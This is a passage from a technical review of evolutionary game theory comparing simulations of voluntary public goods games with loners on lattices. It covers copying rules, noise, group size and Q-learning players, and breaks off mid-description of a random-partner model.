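Takiguchi and Nemoto's equations cover only the compulsory game. With loners, four neighbours can be divided among the three strategies in 15 ways, so the equations would track 45 shares instead of ten, which is still manageable. However, the method neglects short loops, so it would probably describe the voluntary game better on a random graph than on the square lattice.

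In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) used a pair approximation to derive equations for the strategies' shares in group games with any number of strategies. A computer can solve these equations quickly even when there are many strategies. They mention loners as a possible application but work through a game with punishment instead. Their derivation assumes that payoffs barely influence copying, so a player adopts a neighbour's strategy about half the time whatever the two have earned. In the 2002 lattice game, however, whether a player copies its neighbour depends mostly on their payoffs.

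## Group size, lattice shape and the loner's income

Without loners, cooperators on a lattice need a higher return r to survive in larger groups, but when loners are present they need little more than 1 + σ, the return at which a group of cooperators earns as much as loners do. The advantage of voluntary participation therefore grows with group size. The evidence comes mainly from Hauert and Szabó's 2003 study, which compared five arrangements of neighbours with and without the option to stay out.

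### The 2003 simulations

The lattices had 200 by 200 sites, and the loner's income σ was always 0.8. Compulsory runs started with 80% cooperators, because defectors do so well in a random mixture that cooperators could die out by chance from an even start. Voluntary runs started with 20% defectors and 40% each of cooperators and loners. Hauert and Szabó let the population settle for 5,000 Monte Carlo steps, then averaged over another 5,000. Close to the thresholds, they ran some simulations on 300 by 300 sites with 10,000 steps to settle.

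A player's score was its average payoff since its last change of strategy. Players copied only neighbours with higher scores, with a probability proportional to the difference.

Each group consisted of a player and all its neighbours. In the pairwise version, a player met one neighbour at a time, chosen at random from the six on the honeycomb lattice or the eight on the square lattice.

| Game | Compulsory threshold | Entry threshold with loners | Loners die out above | Defectors die out above |
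|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, honeycomb | 1.675 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Pairs, square (eight neighbours) | 1.735 | 1.8 | 1.87 | 1.9375 |
| N = 5, von Neumann | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| N = 7, honeycomb | 2.75 | 1.8 | 3.15 | 3.75 |
| N = 9, Moore | 3.265 | 2.03 | 3.7 | 4.725 |

The last column applies to both games, since any loners have died out by that point. For N = 5, the threshold in the compulsory game is far below the 4.526 given in the 2002 letter, mainly because the copying rule is different.

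### Why larger groups need a higher return

When both groups are full, a cooperator outscores a defector only if its group contains more than N/r more cooperators than the defector's group. At r = 2.4, this difference must exceed 2.1 for N = 5, 2.9 for N = 7 and 3.75 for N = 9. If each player counts only the game centred on its own site, the difference across a straight border between cooperators and defectors is exactly three in all three neighbourhoods. The border cooperators would therefore outscore the defectors opposite them in groups of five or seven, but not nine.

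The 2003 scores also included games centred on a player's neighbours. If a player's score is its average over all the games it belongs to, cooperators on a straight border do better than defectors when r exceeds 2.27 for N = 5, 2.88 for N = 7 and 3 for N = 9. Hauert and colleagues also give 3 for the Moore neighbourhood in the "Red Queen" paper. Borders don't stay straight, so these values can't predict the thresholds exactly, but the measured thresholds of 2.4, 2.75 and 3.265 rise in the same order.

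The return needed for full cooperation rises much more slowly with group size on the lattices than in a well-mixed population. Going from five to nine members on the lattices raised it from 3.1 to 4.725, or about 0.4 per additional member. In a well-mixed population it rises by 1 per additional member, because defectors lose their advantage in full groups only when r reaches N.

Whether large groups are worse for cooperation also depends on whether one holds r or r/N constant. A contributor gets back r/N of each unit, and at the compulsory threshold this share falls from 0.48 in groups of five to 0.36 in groups of nine. Cooperators in the larger groups thus survive despite losing more on each unit they contribute. In *Cooperation in regular lattices*, Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022) studied compulsory games on several two-dimensional lattices. They found that larger groups needed a higher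 r to sustain cooperation, but had more cooperators at the same r/N in the range where both strategies coexisted.

In *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2011) extended the comparison to groups of up to 445 players on a square lattice. When players added up their payoffs from all their groups, the r/N that cooperators needed kept falling as groups grew, with no sign of approaching the well-mixed value of 1. But in one example with groups of 301, cooperators died out at r/N = 0.24, even though the pool multiplied each contribution by about 72. Their clusters expanded at first, but the few remaining defectors then had so many cooperators to exploit that they took over the lattice.

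For the voluntary game, r is the more useful measure because players compare the payoff from participating with a fixed income, and each member of a group of cooperators earns r − 1 whatever the group's size.

### How loners offset group size

A cooperator with a partner and no defecting neighbours earns r − 1 whether it has four neighbours or eight, so it can spread among loners once r exceeds 1 + σ. Larger groups make cooperators more vulnerable to defectors, but cooperators can regain the lost territory after loners take it over. This is why the entry threshold is 1.8 for both N = 5 and N = 7.

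These two results also confirm that cooperators on a lattice can persist at returns below 2, the well-mixed threshold. The earlier simulations with σ = 1 could not show this.

For N = 9, the entry threshold is 2.03 instead of 1.8. Hauert and Szabó don't explain the difference. It may arise because cooperators spread very slowly among loners when r is just above 1 + σ, while a defector with eight neighbours can reach more cooperators. Chance extinctions on a fairly small lattice could also contribute. In the "Red Queen" simulations, which also used N = 9 but a different update rule, cooperators persisted at every r above 1 + σ.

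The gain from voluntary participation is the difference between the compulsory and entry thresholds:

- N = 5: 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6
- N = 7: 2.75 − 1.8 = 0.95
- N = 9: 3.265 − 2.03 = 1.235

Hauert and Szabó instead report the largest gain for N = 7 and suggest that the honeycomb lattice gives cooperators extra help. Their table lists a gain of 1.35 for that lattice, but 1.35 is the width of the range in which all three strategies coexist (3.15 − 1.8). By their definition, the gain is 0.95, and the largest gain is at N = 9. The corrected figures fit their general finding that loners help more in larger groups and remove the evidence for a special honeycomb effect in the group game.

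### Pairs and the size of the loner's income

In the pairwise game with σ = 0.8, loners don't help cooperators at all. On the square lattice, cooperators survive from r = 1.735 in the compulsory game but only from r = 1.8 in the voluntary one. Between these values, loners take over a population that would otherwise keep some cooperators. The players don't lose income, because the average payoff in a compulsory game is r − 1 times the share of cooperators. At r = 1.78 it can't exceed 0.78, less than the 0.8 a loner earns.

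On the honeycomb lattice, cooperators in the compulsory game have already displaced all defectors by r = 1.8. In the voluntary game, they take over as soon as cooperating earns a higher payoff than staying out, and there is no range of r in which all three strategies coexist. On the square lattice, the three coexist in a narrow range, from r = 1.8 to 1.87.

Loners can extend the range of cooperation only if 1 + σ lies below the compulsory threshold. For pairs, σ would have to be below 0.735 on the square lattice and below 0.675 on the honeycomb. Hauert and Szabó state this condition but keep σ at 0.8 to make the games comparable. Relative to the returns cooperators need, this income is therefore high in a pair and modest in a group of nine, where those returns are much higher.

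Loners did help cooperators in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are different and σ was only 0.3. Szabó and Fáth note that cooperators in this game survive on the square lattice at any temptation to defect.

In groups, too, lowering the loner's income, σ, should let cooperators enter at a lower r. If the entry threshold stays at 1 + σ, each reduction of 0.1 in σ adds 0.1 to the gain from voluntary participation. In groups of five, the gain would disappear if σ rose to 1.4.

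A lower income also makes loners less able to displace defectors. At r = 2.7, a defector with one cooperating neighbour in a group of four participants earns 0.675, which is less than a loner income of 0.8 but more than one of 0.5. Loners with a lower income should therefore die out at a lower r, and the range of coexistence should shift down rather than simply widen.

The same calculation helps explain why loners persist so far beyond the point where cooperators need them. For N = 5, they die out 0.3 above the compulsory threshold, a distance equal to a third of the coexistence range. In the 2002 letter the share was only 3%, because returns were so high that loners could displace almost no defectors that had a cooperating neighbour.

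### Group size and the number of neighbours

In the 2003 group games, players in larger groups also had more neighbours to copy from. Hauert separated group size from the number of neighbours in a later simulation, where each player had eight neighbours but played with only four of them, chosen at random for each game. With σ = 1, all three strategies coexisted between r = 2 and r = 3.01, and defectors died out above r = 3.68.

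The full-cooperation threshold is the best value to compare, since it doesn't depend on σ once loners are gone. It is 3.1 for groups of five with four neighbours, 3.68 for groups of five with eight neighbours and 4.725 for groups of nine with eight neighbours. About a third of the increase comes from having more neighbours and two thirds from playing in larger groups. This split is rough because Hauert scored players on a single game, whereas the 2003 study used running averages.

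In the pairwise games, the compulsory threshold also rose with the number of potential partners, from 1.675 with six to 1.735 with eight. Hauert and Szabó attribute this to clusters being more exposed when their members have more neighbours.

But the honeycomb and square lattices also differ in how many neighbours two adjacent players share. Flores and colleagues isolated the effect of shared neighbours by comparing the square lattice with the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons. Each player has four neighbours on both lattices, but two adjacent players share one neighbour on the kagome lattice and none on the square lattice.

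Each player's score came only from its own group, and the noise K was 0.001, so players almost never copied a neighbour who earned less. Cooperators died out on the square lattice at every r below 5, but coexisted with defectors on the kagome lattice for r between 2.5 and 5. Clusters of cooperators on the kagome lattice can keep growing while lines of defectors push into them. With more noise (K = 0.1), the kagome lattice still had more cooperators than the square lattice.

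Lattice shape seems to matter less when players add up their payoffs from all their groups. Two players on opposite sides of a third are not neighbours, but both belong to the group centred on that third player. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) argue in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* that these indirect links have much the same effect as shared neighbours.

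In their pairwise games, cooperators needed the lowest return at an intermediate level of noise on lattices without shared neighbours, but at close to zero noise on a lattice with them. With full groups, cooperators needed the lowest return at close to zero noise on every lattice tested. Flores and colleagues also found that shared neighbours don't always help when payoffs are summed. Because the 2003 scores included neighbours' games, lattice shape probably affected the group results less than it would have if players had counted only their own game.

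### Playing with some neighbours and copying others

In all these lattice games, players copy the neighbours they play with. A worker might instead cooperate with colleagues in other departments but learn from people with the same job. Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, studied this separation of interaction from learning without loners, using the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperators give up some payoff to give their partner a larger benefit.

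Each player played with its four nearest neighbours but copied only from the four diagonal ones. If we colour the lattice like a chessboard, players on black squares play only with players on white squares and copy only from other black squares. With K = 0.5, the outcome depended on the cost of cooperation as a fraction of its benefit:

| Cost divided by benefit | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Above 0.0406 | Defectors only |
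| 0.0074 to 0.0406 | Cooperators equally common on both colours |
| 0.0018 to 0.0074 | Cooperators more common on one colour |
| Below 0.0018 | Usually all cooperators on one colour and all defectors on the other |

Lowering the cost of cooperation thus leads one half of the population to exploit the other. Players on the less cooperative colour earn more on average because their partners cooperate more. The exploited players can't copy them because players copy only from their own colour. Once every black square holds a cooperator and every white square a defector, nobody has a different strategy to copy, so the arrangement is permanent.

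These results don't show whether separating the neighbourhoods helps cooperators survive. When players copied the neighbours they played with, cooperators disappeared above a ratio of 0.0211, about half the limit for separate neighbourhoods. But that figure is for K = 0.1, and the limit varies with the noise and peaks near K = 0.3.

Other work on compulsory games is divided:

- In a prisoner's dilemma where players choose how much to invest, *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that cooperation died out once the playing and copying ranges differed by about 0.5.
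- *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) reports more cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma when the two neighbourhoods differed.
- In Szolnoki and Perc's group games, cooperators needed the lowest returns when players belonged to large groups but copied only their four nearest neighbours.

Szolnoki and Perc suggest that players benefit from collecting payoffs with others they don't copy. This did not always protect cooperators, because large groups also let defectors exploit distant players. The effect is harder to predict with loners. Defectors could still copy loners who earn more, but the loners who shrink a player's group would no longer be the ones that player can copy.

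### Who earns more

More cooperation doesn't necessarily mean higher incomes. In a well-mixed population, all three strategies earn σ on average over a full cycle. On a lattice, cooperators earn considerably more than defectors, and the population's average can be below, near or above σ:

| Simulation | σ | Average payoff where all three strategies coexist |
|---|---|---|
| "Red Queen" paper, N = 9 | 1 | Below σ at low r |
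| 2003, pairs on the square lattice | 0.8 | Below σ |
| 2003, N = 5, 7 and 9 | 0.8 | Very close to σ |
| Voluntary prisoner's dilemma, 2002 | 0.3 per encounter | Above σ |

Cooperators earn more on average than defectors, even though defectors keep taking territory from them. To spread, defectors only need to do well where they border on cooperators. Behind that border, many defectors have nobody left to exploit and earn nothing until loners replace them, which lowers the defectors' average.

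When r is only slightly above 1 + σ, a few defectors are enough to pull the average payoff below σ, which everyone would earn by staying out. Participants earn on average about r − 1 times the share of cooperators among them. At r = 2.2 and σ = 1, about 83% of participants must cooperate for their average to match the loners' income. In the pairwise game at r = 1.82 and σ = 0.8, almost 98% must cooperate.

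At higher returns, participants can include more defectors and still earn as much as loners. The average payoff then stays close to σ for much the same reason as in a well-mixed population, though the match is less exact because players compare themselves only with their neighbours.

The voluntary prisoner's dilemma does better because exploitation lowers the population's total payoff less. With a temptation of b = 1.5, a cooperator and a defector together earn 1.5, more than the 0.6 that two loners earn. In the pairwise public goods game at r = 1.82, the same pair earns 0.82, less than the loners' 1.6. In both games, two cooperators earn more than two loners, and two defectors earn less.

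Even so, Szabó and Hauert found that the average payoff remained far below that of full cooperation. It was lower on random graphs than on the square lattice because cooperators form clusters less easily on random graphs.

The benefit of staying out is much clearer in a comparison with the compulsory game. Below the compulsory threshold, a population without loners ends up all defectors and earns nothing, while one with loners earns about σ. *Evolutionary snowdrift game with loners* reports a similar improvement in a two-player game where cooperating is the better reply to a defector. When cooperation was costly, a lattice without loners filled with defectors who earned nothing, and the average payoff rose substantially where loners survived.

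Average income is highest at values of r where there are no loners. In groups of five, it is about 0.8 where loners persist. At r = 3.1, the last defectors disappear, so everyone cooperates and earns 2.1.

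## How players copy one another

Without loners, cooperators in groups of five on a square lattice need r above 4.526 to survive in Szabó and Hauert's 2002 letter, but only above 2.4 in Hauert and Szabó's 2003 paper. The two simulations use the same payoffs and neighbourhood, but differ in how players calculate their scores and decide whether to copy a neighbour.

### Rules, scores and timing

Most lattice studies use one of these copying rules:

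- Copying the best: a player adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself. Nothing is left to chance.
- Copying in proportion: player x looks at a neighbour y. If y has the higher score, x adopts y's strategy with probability (P(y) − P(x))/M, where M is a constant large enough to keep the probability at or below 1. Players never copy a neighbour who has done worse.
- Copying with noise: the S-shaped rule of the 2002 letter, usually without its cost of switching, τ. Players sometimes copy a neighbour who has done worse.

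The rules differ in how much the size of a score difference affects the chance of copying. Suppose one neighbour outscores a player by 0.2 and another by 0.8. Under proportional copying, the player is four times as likely to copy the second as the first. Under noisy copying with K = 0.1 and no cost of switching, the probabilities are 0.88 and nearly 1, so the size of the lead hardly matters once it is well above K.

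The score can be a player's payoff from the game centred on its own site, the sum of its payoffs from all the games it belongs to, or its average payoff since it last changed strategy. Players can update one at a time or all at once.

The table compares the main studies. "Noisy" and "proportional" refer to the copying rules.

| Study | N | σ | Copying | Score | Timing | Compulsory threshold | Entry threshold | Loners die out above | Defectors die out above |
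|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and Hauert, 2002 | 5 | 1 | Noisy, K = τ = 0.1 | Own game | One at a time | 4.526 | 2 | 4.6005 | not given |
| Hauert and Szabó, 2003 | 5 | 0.8 | Proportional | Average since last switch | One at a time | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Hauert and Szabó, 2003 | 9 | 0.8 | Proportional | Average since last switch | One at a time | 3.265 | 2.03 | 3.7 | 4.725 |
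| Hauert and colleagues, 2002 ("Red Queen") | 9 | 1 | Proportional | Sum of nine games | 80% of players at once | 3.90 | 2 | 4.17 | not given |
| Hauert, 2005 | 5, drawn from 9 | 1 | Proportional | One game | One at a time | 3 | 2 | 3.01 | 3.68 |
| *Statistical physics of human cooperation* | 5 | no loners | Noisy, K = 0.5 | Sum of five games | One at a time | 3.74 | – | – | 5.49 |

The compulsory threshold varies widely with the rules, but the entry threshold is 1 + σ in every voluntary game here except one, where it is slightly higher. Every copying rule favours the higher score, so the choice of rule affects how fast cooperators spread among loners but not the return at which they start to earn more than loners.

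How much voluntary participation helps cooperators therefore depends mostly on how badly they do without it, which varies with the update rule. With σ = 1, loners lower the threshold by about 2.5 under the 2002 rules. Under the 2003 rules for groups of five, they would lower it by only 0.4, if the entry threshold stays at 1 + σ.

### Where the gap comes from

Several later simulations of the compulsory game help explain the difference between 4.526 and 2.4, because they differ from one another in only one setting. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports one set, which used noisy copying as a baseline for a different kind of learning. All figures below are for groups of five on the square lattice.

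| Change | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cost of switching | 4.526 | about 4.58 |
| Score five games instead of one | about 4.58 | 3.74 |
| Update everyone at once, scoring one game | 4.59 | 4.80 |
| Make the noise 3.8 times as strong, scoring five games | 3.74 | 4.33 |

The cost of switching, τ, makes little difference to the threshold. Szolnoki and Perc used the letter's noise and scoring without this cost and found a threshold of about 4.58, while Zheng and colleagues found 4.59. It is therefore probably a coincidence that, near the 2002 threshold, a pair of defectors outscores the cooperators around it by almost exactly τ.

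Scoring matters much more. Summing five payoffs widens the differences between players, so Szolnoki and colleagues scale the noise with the number of games. Summed payoffs with K = 0.5 are equivalent to average payoffs with K = 0.1, the noise in the 2002 letter. With this adjustment, scoring all five games lowers the threshold by more than 0.8. Szabó and Hauert's remark that their single-game shortcut makes little difference is therefore wrong for the threshold, though it may be true of the order in which strategies disappear.

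A lone defector inside a block of cooperators shows one reason for the difference. If players count only their own game, the defector earns 1 more than each neighbour, whatever the value of r. If they average over five games, the gap is 1 − 0.12r, or about 0.55 at r = 3.74. It is smaller because three of the neighbour's five games don't include the defector, and the neighbour earns more in those.

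Noise could explain some of the gap, but timing can't, because players in both the 2002 letter and the 2003 paper updated one at a time. *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations*, the 2021 study of mixed games that supplied the table's final row, multiplied all payoffs by 0.266. Under the noisy rule, this reduces the payoffs' influence by a factor of 3.8, and cooperators then needed a higher r.

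The difference between 3.74 and 2.4 remains to be explained. The 2003 paper used proportional copying instead of noisy copying, and it averaged each player's payoffs since that player's last switch. No study in the first table changed only one of these settings for groups of five, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

Averaging payoffs over time could protect clusters of cooperators. Suppose r = 3 and a cooperator has spent a long time inside a cluster, earning 2 per game. If its neighbor becomes a defector, the defector earns 2.4 in its first games and the cooperator earns 1.4 in its own game, but the cooperator's average is still close to 2. The defector's lead is therefore about 0.4 instead of 1, and under proportional copying the cooperator is less than half as likely to copy it. However, a defector that has run out of cooperators to exploit also keeps a high average for a while,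 and only a simulation could show which effect is larger.

The two studies with groups of nine also found different thresholds, although both used proportional copying. Without loners, cooperators needed r above 3.90 in the "Red Queen" paper and above 3.265 in the 2003 paper. Most players updated simultaneously in the "Red Queen" paper, whereas most updated one at a time in the 2003 paper. The scoring may differ too. According to the "Red Queen" paper's notes, players compared accumulated payoffs, but according to Hauert's later description of that paper's simulations, they compared average payoffs since their last switch. If the later description is correct, timing is the main remaining difference.

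### Copying the best along a straight front

When players copy the best, some outcomes can be worked out by hand. Hauert and colleagues report that a straight front of cooperators advances in the Moore neighbourhood when r is above 3. In this neighbourhood, each player takes part in nine games, one centred on its own site and one on each neighbour's.

Suppose that cooperators fill one half of the lattice and defectors the other. A cooperator in the front row takes part in three games centred one row behind it, with nine cooperators each. It also takes part in three games centred on its own row, with six each, and three centred on the defectors' front row, with three each. The nine games contain 3 × (9 + 6 + 3) = 54 cooperators, counting a player once for each game. Each cooperator in a game adds r/9 to every participant's payoff, and the front cooperator contributes 1 to each game, so it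 earns

54r/9 − 9 = 6r − 9

The defector opposite takes part in nine games: three with six cooperators each, three with three each, and three with none. Cooperators make 27 contributions across these games, so the defector earns 27r/9 = 3r. The cooperator earns more if 6r − 9 > 3r, which means r > 3. The highest-earning neighbour of each defector in the front row is then a cooperator, so the whole row switches to cooperation at once.

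The straight front stands still when r is between 1.8 and 3. A cooperator at the front also looks at the cooperators behind it, who earn 8r − 9. That is more than the defectors' 3r whenever r is above 1.8, so the front cooperator has no reason to switch.

A lone defector inside a block of cooperators earns 8r, more than any cooperator its neighbours can see, so all eight neighbours copy it. The four corners of the resulting three-by-three block of defectors earn 5r, while the cooperators diagonally outside them earn 8r − 9. When r is above 3, those cooperators earn more than the corners, which switch back to cooperation in the next round. In simulations of the compulsory game under this rule, the threshold is also close to 3.

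Proportional copying removes this regularity. At r = 3.8, a cooperator on the front earns 13.8 and the defector opposite earns 11.4, but only some of the defectors along the front switch in any one round. The front becomes ragged, and defectors left in the gaps have more cooperators to exploit. In the "Red Queen" simulations at this r, cooperators depended on loners under proportional copying. When players copied the best instead, loners went extinct and cooperators still thrived. The paper attributes the difference to randomness.

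At r = 2.2, Hauert and colleagues saw travelling waves of all three strategies under both rules, so the waves don't depend on chance in copying. But Hauert warns that when players copy the best on the small 50-by-50 lattice used for the published pictures, cooperators tend to die out within the first few rounds, and a user may have to restart the simulation several times to get the waves.

If all players copy the best and update at once, a symmetrical starting pattern stays symmetrical. Hauert and Szabó mention that with three strategies this produces "evolutionary kaleidoscopes", which they recommend mainly as entertainment.

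### When noise helps

A little noise can help cooperators when players count only one game. Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, simulated 10,000 players in groups of five. At r = 4.8, the share of cooperators first rose and then fell as the noise K increased. At K = 0.01, the outcome was the same as in a well-mixed population, with only defectors below r = 5 and only cooperators above it.

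At r = 4.8, when a cooperator and a neighbouring defector each play one game, the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's equals 0.96 times the difference in the number of cooperators in their groups, minus 1. The defector therefore earns 0.04 more if the cooperator's group has one more cooperator than the defector's, but the cooperator earns 0.92 more if it has two more.

| K | Chance of copying a defector who leads by 0.04 | Chance of copying a cooperator who leads by 0.92 |
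|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

With almost no noise, a payoff lead of 0.04 gets a player copied as reliably as a lead of 0.92. At K = 0.1, defectors lose most of the benefit of their tiny leads, but cooperators keep the benefit of their large ones. At K = 1, cooperators also lose much of theirs. Above r = 5, the cooperator has the smaller lead, so a little noise should hurt cooperation instead. Guan and colleagues found this at r = 5.1.

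Szolnoki and colleagues found that when players add up their scores from all their games, cooperators do best with almost no noise. Summed scores can differ by many more amounts than single-game scores. A player's count is the number of cooperators in its five games, with a cooperator counted again for each game it is in. A cooperator outscores a neighbouring defector if its count is higher by more than 25/r. As r rises from 2.5 to 5, this threshold falls from 10 to 5, and new arrangements start to favour cooperators at r = 2.78, 3.13, 3.57 and 4.17. With single-game scores, no arrangement changes which strategy it favours in that range.

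Flores and colleagues point out that doubling every contribution has the same effect as halving the noise K, so values of K are comparable only between games with payoffs of similar size.

Very strong noise removes the advantage that a lattice gives cooperators. Javarone and Battiston (2016) simulated the game with summed payoffs in *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game*. At K = 0.5, cooperators and defectors coexisted between r = 3.75 and r = 5.5. As K increased, this range narrowed, shrinking to r = 5 near K = 10. Only defectors then survived below that value, and only cooperators above it. At much higher K, players copied almost at random, so either strategy could take over by chance, and r only changed the odds.

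Javarone and Battiston also mixed players who considered payoffs (K = 0.5) with players who ignored them and copied a neighbour half the time. Cooperators and defectors could still coexist when only about 3% of the population considered payoffs.

None of these noise studies included loners. With very strong noise, the voluntary game on a finite lattice must also end in a single strategy, because players who ignore payoffs don't favor a strategy that is becoming rare. The thresholds found in the compulsory game don't establish how much noise the three-way cycle can withstand.

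### Updating at once, and unequal influence

When everyone updates at once, two neighbours can copy each other and swap strategies, which can't happen if they take turns. Simultaneous updating made cooperation harder at low r in Guan and colleagues' simulations, as in Zheng and colleagues' baseline, but led to more cooperators at high r.

They then made some players less influential, so that neighbours were less likely to copy them whatever their scores. At r = 4.8 and K = 0.1, cooperation was most common when about a third of players had full influence if players updated one at a time, or 40% if they updated all at once. This is probably because an influential cooperator surrounds itself with cooperators and gains from them, whereas an influential defector turns its neighbours into defectors and loses the income they provided.

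At the same r, simultaneous updating led to more cooperators than taking turns when players had unequal influence, but to fewer when all players were equally influential. Adding a fixed amount to a threshold therefore can't correct for timing. For the voluntary game, Hauert and colleagues report travelling waves with both kinds of timing but do not give thresholds for both.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

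Players can also adjust without looking at anyone else. In *Self-adjusting rule in spatial voluntary public goods games* (2010), Xu, Wang and colleagues introduced a rule for the voluntary lattice game in which players relied on their own past payoffs. The length of the players' memory strongly affected the average payoff. In *Maintenance of cooperation in a public goods game* (2012), Li, Song and colleagues developed a version with a different standard of success.

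Each player in their model has a probability of cooperating, a probability of defecting and a probability of staying out. After a round in which it cooperated, a player compares its payoff with a benchmark, which is either the loner's income or its own average payoff from cooperating so far, whichever is higher. It then changes its probability of cooperating by

ω × (payoff − benchmark)

within the limits that keep all probabilities between 0 and 1. The probability of staying out changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the probability of defecting stays the same. After defecting, the player adjusts its probability of defecting in the same way. Very occasionally, players choose at random.

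With 10,000 players, groups of five and σ = 1, most players stayed out when r was near 2. Almost everyone took part when r was near 5, but defectors made up more than 40% of the population. This fits the reported payoff of about 2.2 for defectors at r = 5. If 55% of players cooperate, a defector has 2.2 cooperating neighbours on average, and each adds 1 to the defector's payoff.

Under the copying rules, by contrast, defectors become rare or disappear at such high returns. A player using Li and colleagues' rule never compares cooperation with defection. A defector has no reason to change as long as it earns at least as much as it would by staying out and at least as much as defecting usually earns, even if neighboring cooperators earn more.

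Payoffs for cooperators and defectors rose steadily with r, whereas in the copying models the average payoff stays near σ over most of the range where loners persist. The average payoff was highest at an intermediate ω. When ω was very small, players stuck for a long time with choices that yielded less than staying out. They reacted so strongly to a single defector when ω was very large that clusters of cooperators collapsed.

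### Q-learning with loners

Zheng and colleagues replaced copying with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method in which an agent tries actions and repeats those that have led to high rewards. Each of 10,000 players on a square lattice keeps a table of values, one for each action in each situation. A player distinguishes only three situations, according to whether its four neighbours include more cooperators than defectors, equal numbers of each, or fewer cooperators.

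In each round, all players act at once. With probability 0.01, a player chooses at random; otherwise it takes the action with the highest value in its current situation. It earns a payoff π from the game centred on its own site and updates the value Q of the action it took:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (π + γ × best Q in the new situation)

The learning rate α, here 0.1, sets how quickly recent experience replaces older experience. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, sets how much future rewards count. At this γ, an income of 1 in every future round is worth 10 now.

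Without loners, cooperation appeared above r = 3.29, compared with 4.59 under noisy copying. Cooperators were scattered across the lattice instead of forming clusters. In a neighbourhood full of defectors, a player earns nothing by defecting and would lose by being the only cooperator. But players also value reaching a situation with more cooperators, so they occasionally cooperate, which keeps the population from settling into full defection.

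With loners and σ = 1, cooperation appeared above r = 2.02, close to the usual entry threshold. Defectors nearly vanished at low r and never made up more than about 20% of the population. At r = 3.32, just above the threshold for cooperation without loners, cooperators dominated the voluntary game but were scarce in the compulsory one.

The payoffs at r = 2.11 show how this happens:

| The player's four neighbours | Cooperate | Defect | Stay out |
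|---|---|---|---|
| Four cooperators | 1.11 | 1.69 | 1 |
| Three cooperators, one defector | 0.69 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Two cooperators, two defectors | 0.27 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Four defectors | −0.58 | 0 | 1 |
| One cooperator, three loners | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1 |
| Four loners | 1.11 | 0 | 1 |

After a random start, staying out gave the highest average payoff, and players learned to do it in all three situations. After about 10,000 rounds, loners were most common and defectors had almost disappeared. Cooperating then gave a higher payoff than staying out because few defectors remained to exploit cooperators. Cooperators increased until they were about as common as loners in the run Zheng and colleagues analysed.

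A defector among four cooperators still earns the most in that round. But each cooperator with a defecting neighbour now earns less than a loner, so it has reason to stay out, and when it does, the defector earns less in later rounds. Players who care about future rewards can learn this from experience. Cooperation therefore failed when γ, the weight on future rewards, was low, or when α, the learning rate, was so high that players soon forgot what they had learned.

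The last row of the table differs from the standard game. A cooperator who finds no partners normally earns σ, like a loner. Here it earns r − 1, the payoff from playing a public goods game alone, which is more than σ. A single cooperator can therefore bring cooperation back to a population of loners, which usually requires two cooperators to meet. If the simulations used these payoffs, they made it easier for cooperation to recover than it should be, and probably helped keep defectors rare. Cooperation might still recover under the standard rule, because random choices would occasionally put two cooperators next to each other, but Zheng and colleagues' results don't establish this.

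Under Q-learning, the incentives still form the same cycle as under copying, but the travelling waves disappear. The Q-learning study describes this as the disappearance of cyclic dominance, yet it also uses cyclic dominance to explain why no strategy takes over. Under copying, a strategy can spread only from one site to the next, whereas a Q-learner can choose any strategy anywhere. The values of cooperating and staying out rise and fall within each player's table, so players change strategy without a wave having to reach them.

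Players sometimes choose at random, so no strategy disappears for good, and loners were still present as r approached 5. The Q-learning thresholds therefore mark where cooperation becomes common rather than where a strategy goes extinct.

Between r = 2.13 and r = 2.50, a higher return led to less cooperation. Loners stayed at about half the population while defectors replaced cooperators. Zheng and colleagues found that the share of situations in which staying out gives the best immediate payoff is constant over nearly the same interval. At r = 2.5, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour starts to earn more than a loner, and so does a defector with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours. Below that point, a higher r makes defection more rewarding where it already beats staying out, but creates no new situations in which cooperators do better than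 loners. In this interval, putting more weight on the future helped cooperation only up to a point, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to players' wavering between defecting and staying out.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes another Q-learning study of the public goods game with loners. In that study, cooperation was stable at high r, and the share of defectors did not change steadily with the return.

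## Random links and moving players

On a lattice, players interact only with their neighbours, whereas real people also have distant friends, meet strangers and move house. Szabó and Vukov (2004), in *Cooperation for volunteering and partially random partnerships*, studied the voluntary prisoner's dilemma, which is played in pairs. They found that once about 2% of the links on a square lattice led to random players, the shares of the three strategies in the whole population began to oscillate instead of staying steady.

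### Permanent and temporary random partners

Szabó and Vukov compared two kinds of randomness. Every player had four partners in both, so differences in the number of partners could not affect the results.

To give players permanent random partners, they rewired the lattice before the game began. They removed the link between two neighbours, A and B, and linked B to a random player, C. Since C now had five partners, they cut one of its old links, say to D, and linked D to another random player. They repeated this until random links had replaced a share Q of the original ones, then linked the last player left with three partners to A, which also had three. At Q = 0 the network is the square lattice, and at Q = 1 it is the random regular graph that Szabó and Hauert had studied two years earlier.

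The version with temporary random partners kept the lattice intact. At each step, a player drawn at random from the whole population replaced a usual partner with probability P. At P = 1 the population is well mixed.

The loner's income was 0.3 per encounter and the noise K was 0.1. A cooperator exploited by a defector lost 0.1, instead of earning 0 as in the earlier study. Each simulation had at least a million players and started with equal shares of the three strategies.

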